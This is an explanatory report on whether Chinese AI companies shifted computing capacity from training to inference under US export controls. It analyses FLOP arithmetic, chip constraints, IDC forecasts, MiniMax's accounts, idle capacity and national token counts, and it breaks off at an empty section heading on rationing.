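# The shift of Chinese AI computing capacity from training to inference

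## Training, inference and the chips each needs

Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, use specialised chips for two jobs. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. Inference, or serving, runs the finished model to answer requests. Many chips can do both jobs, so a company short of them has to choose between building its next model and serving users of the current one.

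The choice is hard for Chinese companies because the United States has barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts China's share of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China, and the US share at 72%. On one common account, Chinese companies have responded by moving capacity from training to inference. No large Chinese cloud company appears to publish how it divides its chips between the two, so testing that account requires indirect evidence.

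Three of the companies are hyperscalers, which run very large data centres for their own products and for cloud customers. Alibaba, which began in online retail, has a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The independent laboratories are much smaller. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. MiniMax makes language models and consumer apps that run on them. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

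### How a model is made

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model goes through trillions of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills.

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such sequence. The company pretrained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. It then trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters are updated based on the score for each attempt. Finally, DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, in which the final model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists gave to each token.

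### Counting the work

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications and additions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave two approximations that are still widely used. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes during inference, and about 6N for each token in training. Inference consists only of a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter because the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

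Most recent Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion. Its pretraining compute comes to 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Serving T tokens takes as much arithmetic as training the model when 2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D. A model of any size therefore reaches this point once it has processed three times as many tokens in service as in training. For V4-Pro that is 99 trillion tokens, which a service handling a trillion tokens a day would pass in a little over three months.

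The two approximations also reproduce a published total. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) lists 2.64 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters, 27.4 billion training tokens and 50 billion inference tokens. The formulas give 1.64 × 10^20 FLOP for training and 1.0 × 10^20 for inference.

The 6ND figure covers only one successful pretraining run, but a laboratory also uses chips for experiments, failed attempts and post-training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which includes MiniMax and Zhipu, found that most of this spending went to work other than the final run. Inference therefore needs much less compute to match the final run than to match all of a company's model development.

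The 2N figure ignores attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The rule therefore works for short chats but can be badly wrong for agents that carry long histories. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the rule's weaknesses, along with its assumption that all models share one architecture. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, the extra arithmetic for attention equals 2N multiplied by the context length and divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). At a width of 8,000, attention adds about 1% for a context of 1,000 tokens but doubles the total at 96,000. Newer designs greatly reduce this extra arithmetic. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that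 its predecessor V3.2 needed, whereas the 2N rule would have put it above V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

### Prefill and decode

A count of FLOP also doesn't show the difference between the two stages of answering a request. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decode, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

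Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between a chip's memory and its processing units, limits decode, while arithmetic capacity limits prefill for all but short prompts. During decode the chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory for each new token. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so decoding for a single user involves about one operation per byte fetched. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, can perform nearly 300 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so serving one user at a time would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. During prefill the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to every token of the prompt. Arithmetic becomes the limit once the prompt reaches about 1,000 tokens, according to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), which also measured prefill on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and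 found about 97% of its memory bandwidth unused at 4,000 tokens.

*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated versions of the H100 with fewer resources. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% slowed prefill by only 17%, and halving arithmetic capacity slowed decode by only 22%. The simulations used one older model with 176 billion parameters, all of them active, and the percentages will differ for other models. Still, the results matter for export-limited chips, because a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory loses much less of its value for decode than for training or prefill.

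Operators can use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by batching, which means fetching each parameter once and using it for many users' tokens. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a single request can keep a prefill chip busy, but decode chips need tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to fully use their memory bandwidth. The benefit of batching is limited because the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each request. Decode can become limited by arithmetic when contexts are short and the batch is very large, but with long contexts it usually stays limited by memory.

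Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate machines and pass the KV cache from one to the other, which lets them use different chips for the two stages. This also makes arithmetic capacity a poor measure of how many users a stock of chips can serve. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (serving models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

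### From FLOP to chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a job uses, and it is needed to convert FLOP into a number of chips. In its work on research spending, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, which uses chips less fully. If serving runs at half the utilisation of pretraining, as the midpoints of those ranges suggest, it takes up as much chip time as the training run after one and a half times the training tokens. For V4-Pro, that is about 50 trillion tokens, instead of 99 trillion at equal utilisation. The correction is rough, since long prompts raise utilisation and stored KV caches let a service skip processing part of a prompt.

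The same figures show why a large training run needs so many chips. Take V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, working at 16-bit precision. At 15–35% utilisation, finishing in 90 days would take between 3,600 and 8,400 chips. (This is an illustration; DeepSeek may have used other chips, another precision or another schedule.)

Each of those chips handles part of the model or part of the data, and at every step they must exchange results before any of them can continue, so a slow link or a single failed chip can hold up the rest. Training also needs many chips for their combined memory. In post-training, DeepSeek's software keeps a master copy of the expert parameters, which make up most of the model, at 32 bits each. At that precision, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 6.4 terabytes, the entire memory of ten eight-chip H100 machines, and the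 run has to store other data as well.

Serving is easier to split up than training. One user's request does not depend on another's, so a company can place copies of a model on separate groups of chips that never communicate. The model that Zhang and colleagues simulated fits on one eight-chip machine. V4-Pro needs at least two joined together, because at 4 bits per parameter it fills about 0.8 terabytes and one such machine holds 0.64 terabytes. Since each copy needs only a handful of machines, compared with several hundred for training, a company can serve from scattered sites or use chips whose links and software are too weak for a big training run.

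### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because most of the time it takes goes into generating answers, which is inference.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning loop. The system draws a batch of tasks, and the current model writes several answers to each, a step known as rollout. A checking program or another model scores the answers. The training software updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, copies the new parameters to the machines that generate text, and starts again. Old answers become less useful for training as the model changes, so the model has to keep writing new ones.

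In earlier measurements collected in the survey, rollout took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per step. In the survey's own tests, it took 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long chains of reasoning. Answer length seems to explain much of the spread. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 or longer.

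These are shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is smaller. If the update uses each generated token once, generation takes 2N FLOP per token and the update takes 6N, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the total. Generation takes so long because it is mostly decode. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint on rollout, as in ordinary serving. Chips also sit idle while the longest answers in a batch finish.

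A chip that suits decode therefore also suits a large part of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek runs its rollouts as a text-generation service, with the same 4-bit parameters that it uses for customers. The cluster's scheduler can interrupt any task to free chips for a more urgent one, and the service logs every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped. If customer traffic shares such a cluster, the split between training and inference can change from hour to hour, so any single figure for it is an average.

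Rollout differs from serving customers because the slowest answer can delay the whole loop, and because the generating software must compute probabilities that agree with the training software's, or the updates go wrong. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, separates inference during training from inference at deployment, and the distinction matters for any estimate of Chinese computing. Rollout is training by purpose, since it produces a better model, but someone who looked only at the software and the chips would probably count it as inference. They would then report that a laboratory was doing less training when it was doing more.

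### How much inference to expect

A large inference share is not in itself a sign of a chip shortage. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer free to choose should devote similar amounts of compute to training and inference. The argument is that, within limits, about ten times more training can cut the inference needed for the same quality about tenfold, for instance by training a smaller model on more data. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. The best split depends on how much inference the extra training saves. If ten times more training cut inference a hundredfold, the best split would be two thirds for training and one third for inference.

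In this model, the size of the budget does not affect the split between training and inference. A company with a tenth as many chips should divide them in the same proportions, so a shortage alone would not shift it towards inference. A shift could occur if demand exceeded what the company expected when it chose how large a model to train, or if some of its chips were unfit for training. Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in the argument: the trade-off may hold only up to a point, developers cannot foresee demand, and memory bandwidth may constrain inference more tightly than training. Against this rough baseline, an inference share of about half is unremarkable, but one of 90% would need explaining.

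### Three meanings of "shift"

A "shift to inference" may mean that inference takes a larger share of a company's existing chips, that it takes a larger share of new spending, or that the absolute amount of training has fallen. A hypothetical company with 100 identical chips, 60 of them used for training, illustrates the difference.

| | Training chips | Inference chips | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
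| At the start | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After moving 20 existing chips to inference | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| After buying 100 more chips, 80 of them for inference | 80 | 120 | 60% |

Inference ends up with 60% of capacity in both cases, but training capacity shrinks by a third when existing chips are reassigned and grows by a third when new spending favors inference. Reassigning chips directly slows work on the next model. When new spending favors inference, training runs can still get larger than before, even if they grow more slowly than those of US competitors. If the 80 new chips could not have trained a large model anyway, buying them took only money away from training.

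Each meaning of "shift" needs different evidence. Purchase orders and spending plans are evidence about new capacity. If a company rationed its own researchers' computing time, that would suggest it was reassigning chips it already had. Showing an absolute fall in training would require data on the size and number of training runs over time, including reinforcement learning.

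## Estimates of how Chinese AI compute is divided

The closest thing to a direct estimate is a forecast from the market research company IDC. *China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026), its summary of a May conference in Beijing, puts inference at over 70% of "intelligent computing demand" by 2027. (Intelligent computing is the usual Chinese term for computing on AI chips.) IDC does not define demand, which could mean chips, servers, spending or hours of use. It also does not say whether the figure is for China or the world. The conference was mainly about China, but the next sentence of the summary forecasts the world market for AI servers.

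### The history of the 70% figure

The estimate dates back to at least late 2023, when IDC and the server maker Inspur compiled *2023-2024年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告*, an assessment of China's AI computing. It forecast that inference would account for 72.6% of AI servers in China by 2027, with servers classified by workload. Training servers made up 49.4% in the first half of 2023, and IDC expected them to make up 58.7% for the whole year, leaving 41.3% for inference.

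Inference had been ahead in 2022, with 58.4%. IDC attributed training's majority in 2023 to the rise of large models. It expected inference to regain the lead in 2024, with about 68–71% of servers from then until 2026, because models would mature and companies would put them into products. IDC did not cite chip shortages as a reason for the change.

A server count is a poor measure of computing power because a machine with eight H100s counts the same as one with a few older chips. The count also covers every kind of AI. In IDC's 2023 survey of Chinese companies, computer vision was still the most common AI technology, and no more than 30% had adopted natural language processing. Many of the inference servers of 2022 were presumably used to recognise faces or speech, which has little bearing on whether a laboratory can train its next language model.

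A smaller share of servers also does not necessarily mean less training. In the same report, IDC expected China's AI server market to grow from $9.1 billion in 2023 to $13.4 billion in 2027, and total AI computing capacity to grow from 414 to 1,117 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). If the workload shares apply to spending, annual spending on training servers falls from $5.3 billion to $3.7 billion. If they apply to capacity, training capacity grows from 243 to 306 EFLOPS. Both could happen at once, since a country that buys fewer training servers each year can still add to its stock.

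China's computing capacity then grew faster than IDC had forecast. In February 2025 the journalist Gu Yekai reported that IDC now put capacity at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, compared with the 497 it had forecast, and expected 1,037 in 2025. The new 2025 forecast was close to what IDC had originally expected for 2027. Even if training used only 30% of the 1,037 EFLOPS, it would have more capacity than in 2023, when it used most of the servers.

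Later articles also dropped the forecast's original unit. The Chinese business magazine Caijing repeated the 2027 figures, 27.4% for training and 72.6% for inference, as shares of compute, and ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, a newsletter article from early 2025, repeated them in English. IDC's statement of May 2026 may be a new calculation or the old one rounded down. Either way, it is a forecast, not a measurement of how Alibaba or ByteDance uses its chips.

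### MiniMax's accounts

Company accounts are better evidence where they separate training from inference. Companies normally record the cost of serving customers under cost of sales, and the cost of developing new models under research and development (R&D). In its Hong Kong listing prospectus, MiniMax describes its R&D expenses as mainly cloud services for training.

MiniMax is a convenient case because it owns almost no computers. Its property and equipment were worth $1.1 million in September 2025, so nearly all its computing is recorded as an expense in the year the company uses it. A hyperscaler buys chips as long-lived assets and records the capital spending the same way whether it later uses them to train models or to serve them.

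The table shows MiniMax's two cost lines beside IDC's server shares. The 2025 costs come from a summary of MiniMax's annual results on the website Taibo, with cost of sales calculated as revenue minus gross profit. IDC's figures from 2023 onwards are forecasts it made in late 2023.

| Year | Inference share of AI servers in China | MiniMax cost of sales, $ million | MiniMax R&D, $ million | Cost of sales as a share of the two |
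|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 58% | 0 | 10.6 | 0% |
| 2023 | 41% | 4.3 | 70.0 | 6% |
| 2024 | 68–71% | 26.8 | 189.0 | 12% |
| 2025 | 68–71% | 59.0 | 253 | 19% |
| 2026 | 68–71% | – | – | – |
| 2027 | 73% | – | – | – |

MiniMax moved towards inference. Its cost of sales more than doubled in 2025 while R&D rose by a third, and cost of sales tripled as a share of the two combined in two years. But training spending grew throughout. Operating expenses rose from $14.4 million in 2022 to $290.4 million in 2024, and MiniMax attributes most of that growth to cloud services for training. It gave the same reason for the rise in R&D in 2025.

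The last column only roughly approximates the inference share of compute. R&D includes the salaries of a team of about 300, which makes the share too low. If only half of R&D in 2025 paid for training compute and all of cost of sales paid for inference, inference would be 32% of the combined compute spending. MiniMax calls training the main item in R&D, so the share calculated this way is probably lower.

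Free users are a bigger problem because a company can treat the cost of serving them as marketing, which would leave it out of cost of sales. MiniMax's products averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and fewer than 1.8 million people paid for anything. MiniMax's selling and distribution expenses in that period were $39.3 million. Counting all of that as inference, and again only half of R&D as training, brings the inference share to 47%, which is still less than half. This is an extreme assumption because MiniMax also pays for ordinary promotion.

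MiniMax's accounts presumably count text generation during reinforcement learning as training. They also measure spending rather than chip use, and an hour on a chip in a large, tightly connected cluster may cost more than an hour on a chip that only serves users. The share of MiniMax's chips used for inference could therefore be somewhat higher than inference's share of its spending.

### Why a small laboratory differs from a hyperscaler

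MiniMax's split can't simply be applied to Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. A training run takes the same compute however many people use the finished model, whereas inference grows with use. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the audience of ByteDance's Doubao at 345 million a month, more than twelve times MiniMax's. If the two companies had similar models and similar use per person, ByteDance would need about twelve times as much inference for each unit of training. ByteDance can also afford to train more, so the real difference in shares should be smaller.

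The two groups also differ greatly in size. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) surveyed 13 companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax. Three of the others, Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu, together made capital investments of 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in the first half of 2026, about a hundred times what MiniMax spent on R&D and cost of sales in all of 2025. Even precise figures for Zhipu and MiniMax would cover only a small part of Chinese computing.

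Rhodium describes the laboratories as major customers for the hyperscalers' AI computing. When a laboratory rents chips from a hyperscaler for a training run, the hyperscaler earns cloud revenue and the laboratory records a training expense. An analyst who treated all cloud business as inference would misclassify those chips. Cloud revenue is therefore a poor substitute for the split between training and inference, which the hyperscalers don't publish.

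### Nvidia chips missing from Chinese clouds

A July 2025 review of Asian cloud companies' services by the research firm Omdia points towards training. Chinese hyperscalers had stockpiled the H800 and the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, but according to Omdia's *China Hyperscalers Commercialize AI Amid Export Restrictions but Modern GPUs Remain Limited*, both were hard to find in their cloud services. This suggested to Omdia that the companies mainly used the chips to develop their own models. Omdia added that the hyperscalers' research papers often mention training on Western chips.

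Omdia's claim that the best chips went to training is compatible with IDC's forecast that inference would account for more than two thirds of servers in the same period. A company could train on a few good machines and serve users from many weaker ones. Counting servers would then greatly understate training's share of the useful computation.

But chips that customers can't rent aren't necessarily used for training. They may run the company's own chatbot or a model that outside customers pay for by the token. Omdia found that nearly all the companies it studied sold access to models by the token, without letting customers choose a chip. Its conclusion that the unrented chips were used for training is more convincing for the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic power, than for the H20, whose weak arithmetic and fast memory suit it to decode. Omdia directly observed only that hyperscalers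 kept their modern Nvidia chips out of the rental market. Its account of how they used those chips is a guess made before demand surged in 2026.

Omdia also considered Alibaba's Yitian 710, a general-purpose processor, an economical way to serve small models such as Qwen3 to businesses with few users. Counts of AI chips don't include inference on such processors. In mid-2025 there were few options for renting Chinese AI chips in the public cloud, except at Baidu and Huawei, so that market offered little evidence of how companies used those chips.

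### Idle capacity and national totals

Applying any of these percentages to China's total capacity would overstate the amount of computing done, because much of that capacity is idle. IDC calculates its total from the 16-bit arithmetic ratings of the country's AI chips. H3C's *双轮驱动人工智能产业加速发展*, a presentation by a Chinese maker of network equipment, cites a similar figure from the industry ministry, 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. Such totals describe what the chips could do at full speed, whether or not anyone has work for them or can connect them to one another.

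ChinaTalk's article, which draws on two long reports in the Chinese press, traces the idle capacity to the boom of 2023, when companies and local governments rushed to buy chips, often without the staff to run them or a customer nearby. The news site TMTPost estimated that AI computing centres provided 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that users took up only 32% of them. This figure counts the hours used and doesn't measure how much of each chip's computing power was used during those hours. A chip that is busy for a third of the time at 30% of its peak speed does a tenth of the work it is rated for.

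A large part of this capacity could never have trained a big model. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, described some 10,000-chip clusters as "fake" because their chips are spread across several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. In others, which he called "pseudo" clusters, the chips share a building, but the owner splits them among separate models and can't run them as one machine. Neither kind can use all 10,000 chips for a single training run, but either could serve users if it had suitable software and enough customers.

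Putting idle chips to use can therefore increase inference's share of computing without reducing training. In a country with 100 identical chips, for example, 20 might be training models, 12 running inference for users and 68 idle. If operators then find customers for 30 of the idle chips, inference rises from 38% to 68% of the chips in use, while 20 chips are still training models. A chart of workload shares would make it look as if many companies had given up training runs, although none had.

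Training demand in China fell in 2024, when by several accounts there were chips to spare. In September of that year, renting an Nvidia chip cost less in China than in the United States. Many companies had dropped their plans for general-purpose models. TMTPost reported that only about 10% of 188 officially approved models were still in active training, though ChinaTalk warns that the figure has no source. Caijing reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu slowed their training for a while because they had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 and had no newer generation to match.

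A shortage of compute could still explain a fall in training during the glut, because most of the surplus capacity was poor. DeepSeek's chief executive repeatedly complained in the same period that his company was short of compute. A laboratory able to train a leading model needed a large working cluster, which a half-empty data centre in a remote province could not provide.

Two years later, China still has both a surplus and a shortage of AI compute. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the shortage of advanced capacity to fast-growing token use, and the underuse of lower- and middle-grade capacity to incompatible software, poor matching of supply to demand and inadequate scheduling.

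Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports a similar account from speakers at a Shanghai conference in November. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, listed three mismatches: the chips on offer may suit training when a customer needs inference, or the reverse; capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others; and the places with cheap power have few customers. Zheng proposed separate measures for chips that are installed, assigned to a customer, and steadily doing productive work, all of which are included in a national total.

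China's data-centre capacity is also hard to estimate. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, from over 1,000 sites, is 24 gigawatts. These sites also house ordinary servers, so their vacancy rates are weak evidence about AI chips in particular. According to H3C, about 63% of rack space was full at the eight hubs of the government's national computing programme.

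Domestic totals also leave out computing abroad. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese hyperscalers rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western clouds. If a larger share of those chips is used for training than of the chips in China, domestic totals overstate how far the companies have moved towards inference.

### Comparison with other countries

IDC forecasts that Japan will also shift from training to inference by 2027, even though US export controls do not bar it from buying Nvidia's best chips.

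If IDC's 70% figure from May 2026 is a forecast for the world, it is mainly a forecast for the United States, which by Epoch AI's count has 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022. Even if every chip elsewhere did only inference, US chips would have to spend 58% of their capacity on it for the world to reach 70%. This rough check treats IDC's undefined "demand" as computing power and assumes that the US share holds until 2027. If the figure is for China alone, it is close to what IDC forecast in 2023, when it expected models to mature and enter use.

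Neither reading supports chip scarcity as the main cause of a rising inference share. The share should rise in any country whose models become popular, and Epoch AI's argument for roughly equal spending on training and inference applies to rich and poor developers alike. Scarcity might still make Chinese companies shift toward inference further or sooner than US ones. Showing that would require comparable figures for companies with similar numbers of users, which IDC's forecasts and MiniMax's accounts don't provide.

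Even if China and the United States devoted the same share of AI investment to training, China would spend far less on it. Rhodium Group expects the Chinese companies in its survey to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for US data centres. At a 30% share, the United States would spend $240 billion on training and China $42 billion. If the Chinese companies put the entire $139 billion into training, leaving nothing for serving users, they would spend little more than half of that US amount.

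## Growth in demand for AI services and the rationing of 2026

In 2026, demand for Chinese companies' AI services grew much faster than their computing capacity. When requests exceeded what a company's serving chips could handle, as happened repeatedly, it had to add chips, turn users away or reduce the computing power each request used. One source of extra chips was the company's own training cluster, since a training run can start a week late but chatbot users expect answers within seconds.

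### The national token count

China's National Data Administration, the government's data regulator, measures demand by the number of tokens that AI models process each day. Its count rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (2026). The table compares the national count with figures for the Doubao models from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business.

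| Date | China, tokens a day | Doubao models, tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | 120 billion (May) |
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion | – |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | under 18 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | – |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | over 120 trillion (early April) |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | over 180 trillion |

The national figures for 2025 come from TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) and GMT Eight's *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China’s AI* (2026). The June 2026 figure comes from 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, a newspaper report citing the state broadcaster CCTV. *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* (李, 2026) gives Doubao's figures for May 2024 and June 2026. Volcano Engine also said that Doubao's usage had grown more than tenfold in a year, which implies less than 18 trillion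 tokens in June 2025.

The jump to 500 trillion is hard to explain by growth alone. If both series count the same thing, everyone except ByteDance processed about 20 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and 320 trillion in June, a 16-fold rise in three months. Their combined use had less than doubled over the preceding nine months. A wider definition or a larger set of reporting companies seems more likely to explain most of the jump than the rapid spread of agents that spring. The new figure has not fully replaced the old one. 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated it in September, but 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026) shows that speakers at a press conference in November still cited the 140 trillion for March.

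The figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. GMT Eight reports an official total of about 21,100 trillion tokens for the year, an average of 58 trillion a day. If daily usage had grown steadily from 1 trillion to 30 trillion tokens in the first half and from 30 trillion to 100 trillion in the second, the total would be only about 14,800 trillion. The official total is possible only if usage jumped early in each half and then levelled off.

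证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) counts only tokens from models that customers use through public clouds. It reports 1,944 trillion for 2025, less than a tenth of the official total. Volcano Engine supplied 49.5% of these, or under 3 trillion a day, which suggests that most of Doubao's tokens went to ByteDance's own products.

*How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) also concludes that public cloud services can't account for the national figure. It points to ByteDance, and in particular to AI-generated video, since one clip can use tens of millions of tokens. Companies that run models on their own machines add an unknown amount. Video and text tokens may need very different amounts of computing, so a total that mixes them is a poor guide to the number of chips in use.

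Rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models, do not measure Chinese demand either. *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (袁, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 18.81 trillion tokens there in a week of June 2026. That is 2.7 trillion a day, about half a percent of the national daily count, and many of the developers are outside China.

Officials and executives acknowledge some of these problems. Xinhua's *“词元”何以成数博会热词* (2026) reported that a vice-president of the payments company Ant Group and other participants at an industry fair in August said that token volume was not the same as business value and that standards for measuring and pricing tokens were not yet uniform. In November the head of the National Data Administration said the agency would improve the standards for metering and billing, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026).

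Doubao's figures are a safer guide to growth because they come from one company, although ByteDance has an interest in reporting large numbers. The figures rose more than tenfold in the year to June 2026. China's total AI computing capacity roughly tripled over about the same period, from the 788 EFLOPS that the industry ministry counted in June 2025 to 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026. The second figure is from 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), which also reports that the electricity use of internet data services rose by just over 40% in a year. Better serving software and smaller models reduced the computing needed per token, which must have made up part of the difference. Companies could handle the rest by using idle chips, giving inference a larger share of their capacity or limiting what users could do.

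### Why agents use more tokens than chat

User numbers grew much more slowly than token use. China's AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). Doubao led with 382 million, ahead of Qwen (167 million) and DeepSeek (130 million). Most of the growth in tokens must therefore have come from heavier use per person, from businesses or from video.

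Agents and coding tools account for a large part of the growth in demand. A chatbot usually calls the model once for each question. An agent calls it repeatedly as it searches for information, reads the results, runs a program, looks at the error message and tries again. At each step the model needs the instructions and everything that has happened so far, so the software resends them with every call.

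Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fiftieth 108,000. Over 50 calls the model reads 2.95 million tokens, whereas a short question and answer might come to 1,000. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises the total to 10.9 million, nearly four times as much, because each call rereads the growing history. Only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens are new, and the other 96% are repeats that the service can often take from the KV cache.

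Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that agents such as OpenClaw, a popular program that carries out tasks on a user's computer, need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. Yang cites a study of OpenRouter in which programming grew from 11% of usage in early 2024 to more than half. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so programming's share among ordinary Chinese users is probably much lower.

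Tencent's WorkBuddy, an office agent launched in March 2026, shows that relatively few users can generate a very large number of tokens. By early November it had over 10 million daily users and processed over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026), an account of Tencent's third-quarter results. That is about 10 million tokens per user per day. Doubao's app has over 200 million daily users, so even if they had used all 180 trillion of the Doubao models' tokens in June, each would have used less than 900,000.

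Tencent believes that WorkBuddy uses more language-model tokens than any other AI application in China. The Doubao figure is larger, but it covers a family of models rather than a single application, including models that other companies use through ByteDance's cloud.

### One day of serving against a training run

If WorkBuddy ran on a hypothetical model with 21 billion active parameters, serving it for one day would take slightly more computation than pretraining that model on 30 trillion tokens. Serving takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so processing a day's 100 trillion tokens would take 2 × 21 billion × 100 trillion, or 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, for a total of 6 × 21 billion × 30 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

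If 90% of the tokens come from the cache, the service has to compute only 10 trillion a day, which takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, its total compute matches that of the pretraining run after nine days.

| | Tokens computed per day | FLOP per day | Days to match pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 100 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 0.9 |
| 90% of tokens cached | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 9 |

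This is an illustration, not an estimate of Tencent's computing. WorkBuddy runs many models, including Hy4 flash, which has only 12 billion active parameters, and Tencent's actual cache rate may differ from 90%. Cached tokens also take up chip time, because the chip still has to read the cache from memory. ByteDance's prices reflect this. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million input tokens, or 1.2 yuan if they are in the cache. At a 90% cache rate the average is 1.68 yuan, which is 28% of the full price, rather than the 10% it would be if cached tokens were free.

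The same arithmetic gives a rough number of chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If serving achieves 10% of that rate, which is within the range Epoch AI assumed for reinforcement learning, the uncached service needs about 490,000 H100s working around the clock and the cached service about 49,000.

It also casts further doubt on the national count as a measure of computing. At the same model size and utilisation, 500 trillion uncached tokens a day would need chips rated at about 2,430 EFLOPS, almost exactly China's entire AI capacity in July 2026. Many of the country's chips were idle or training models, so most of the tokens must have been cached, come from much smaller models, or needed far less computing than ordinary text. Chinese companies also serve some users from chips abroad, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

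### What companies rationed

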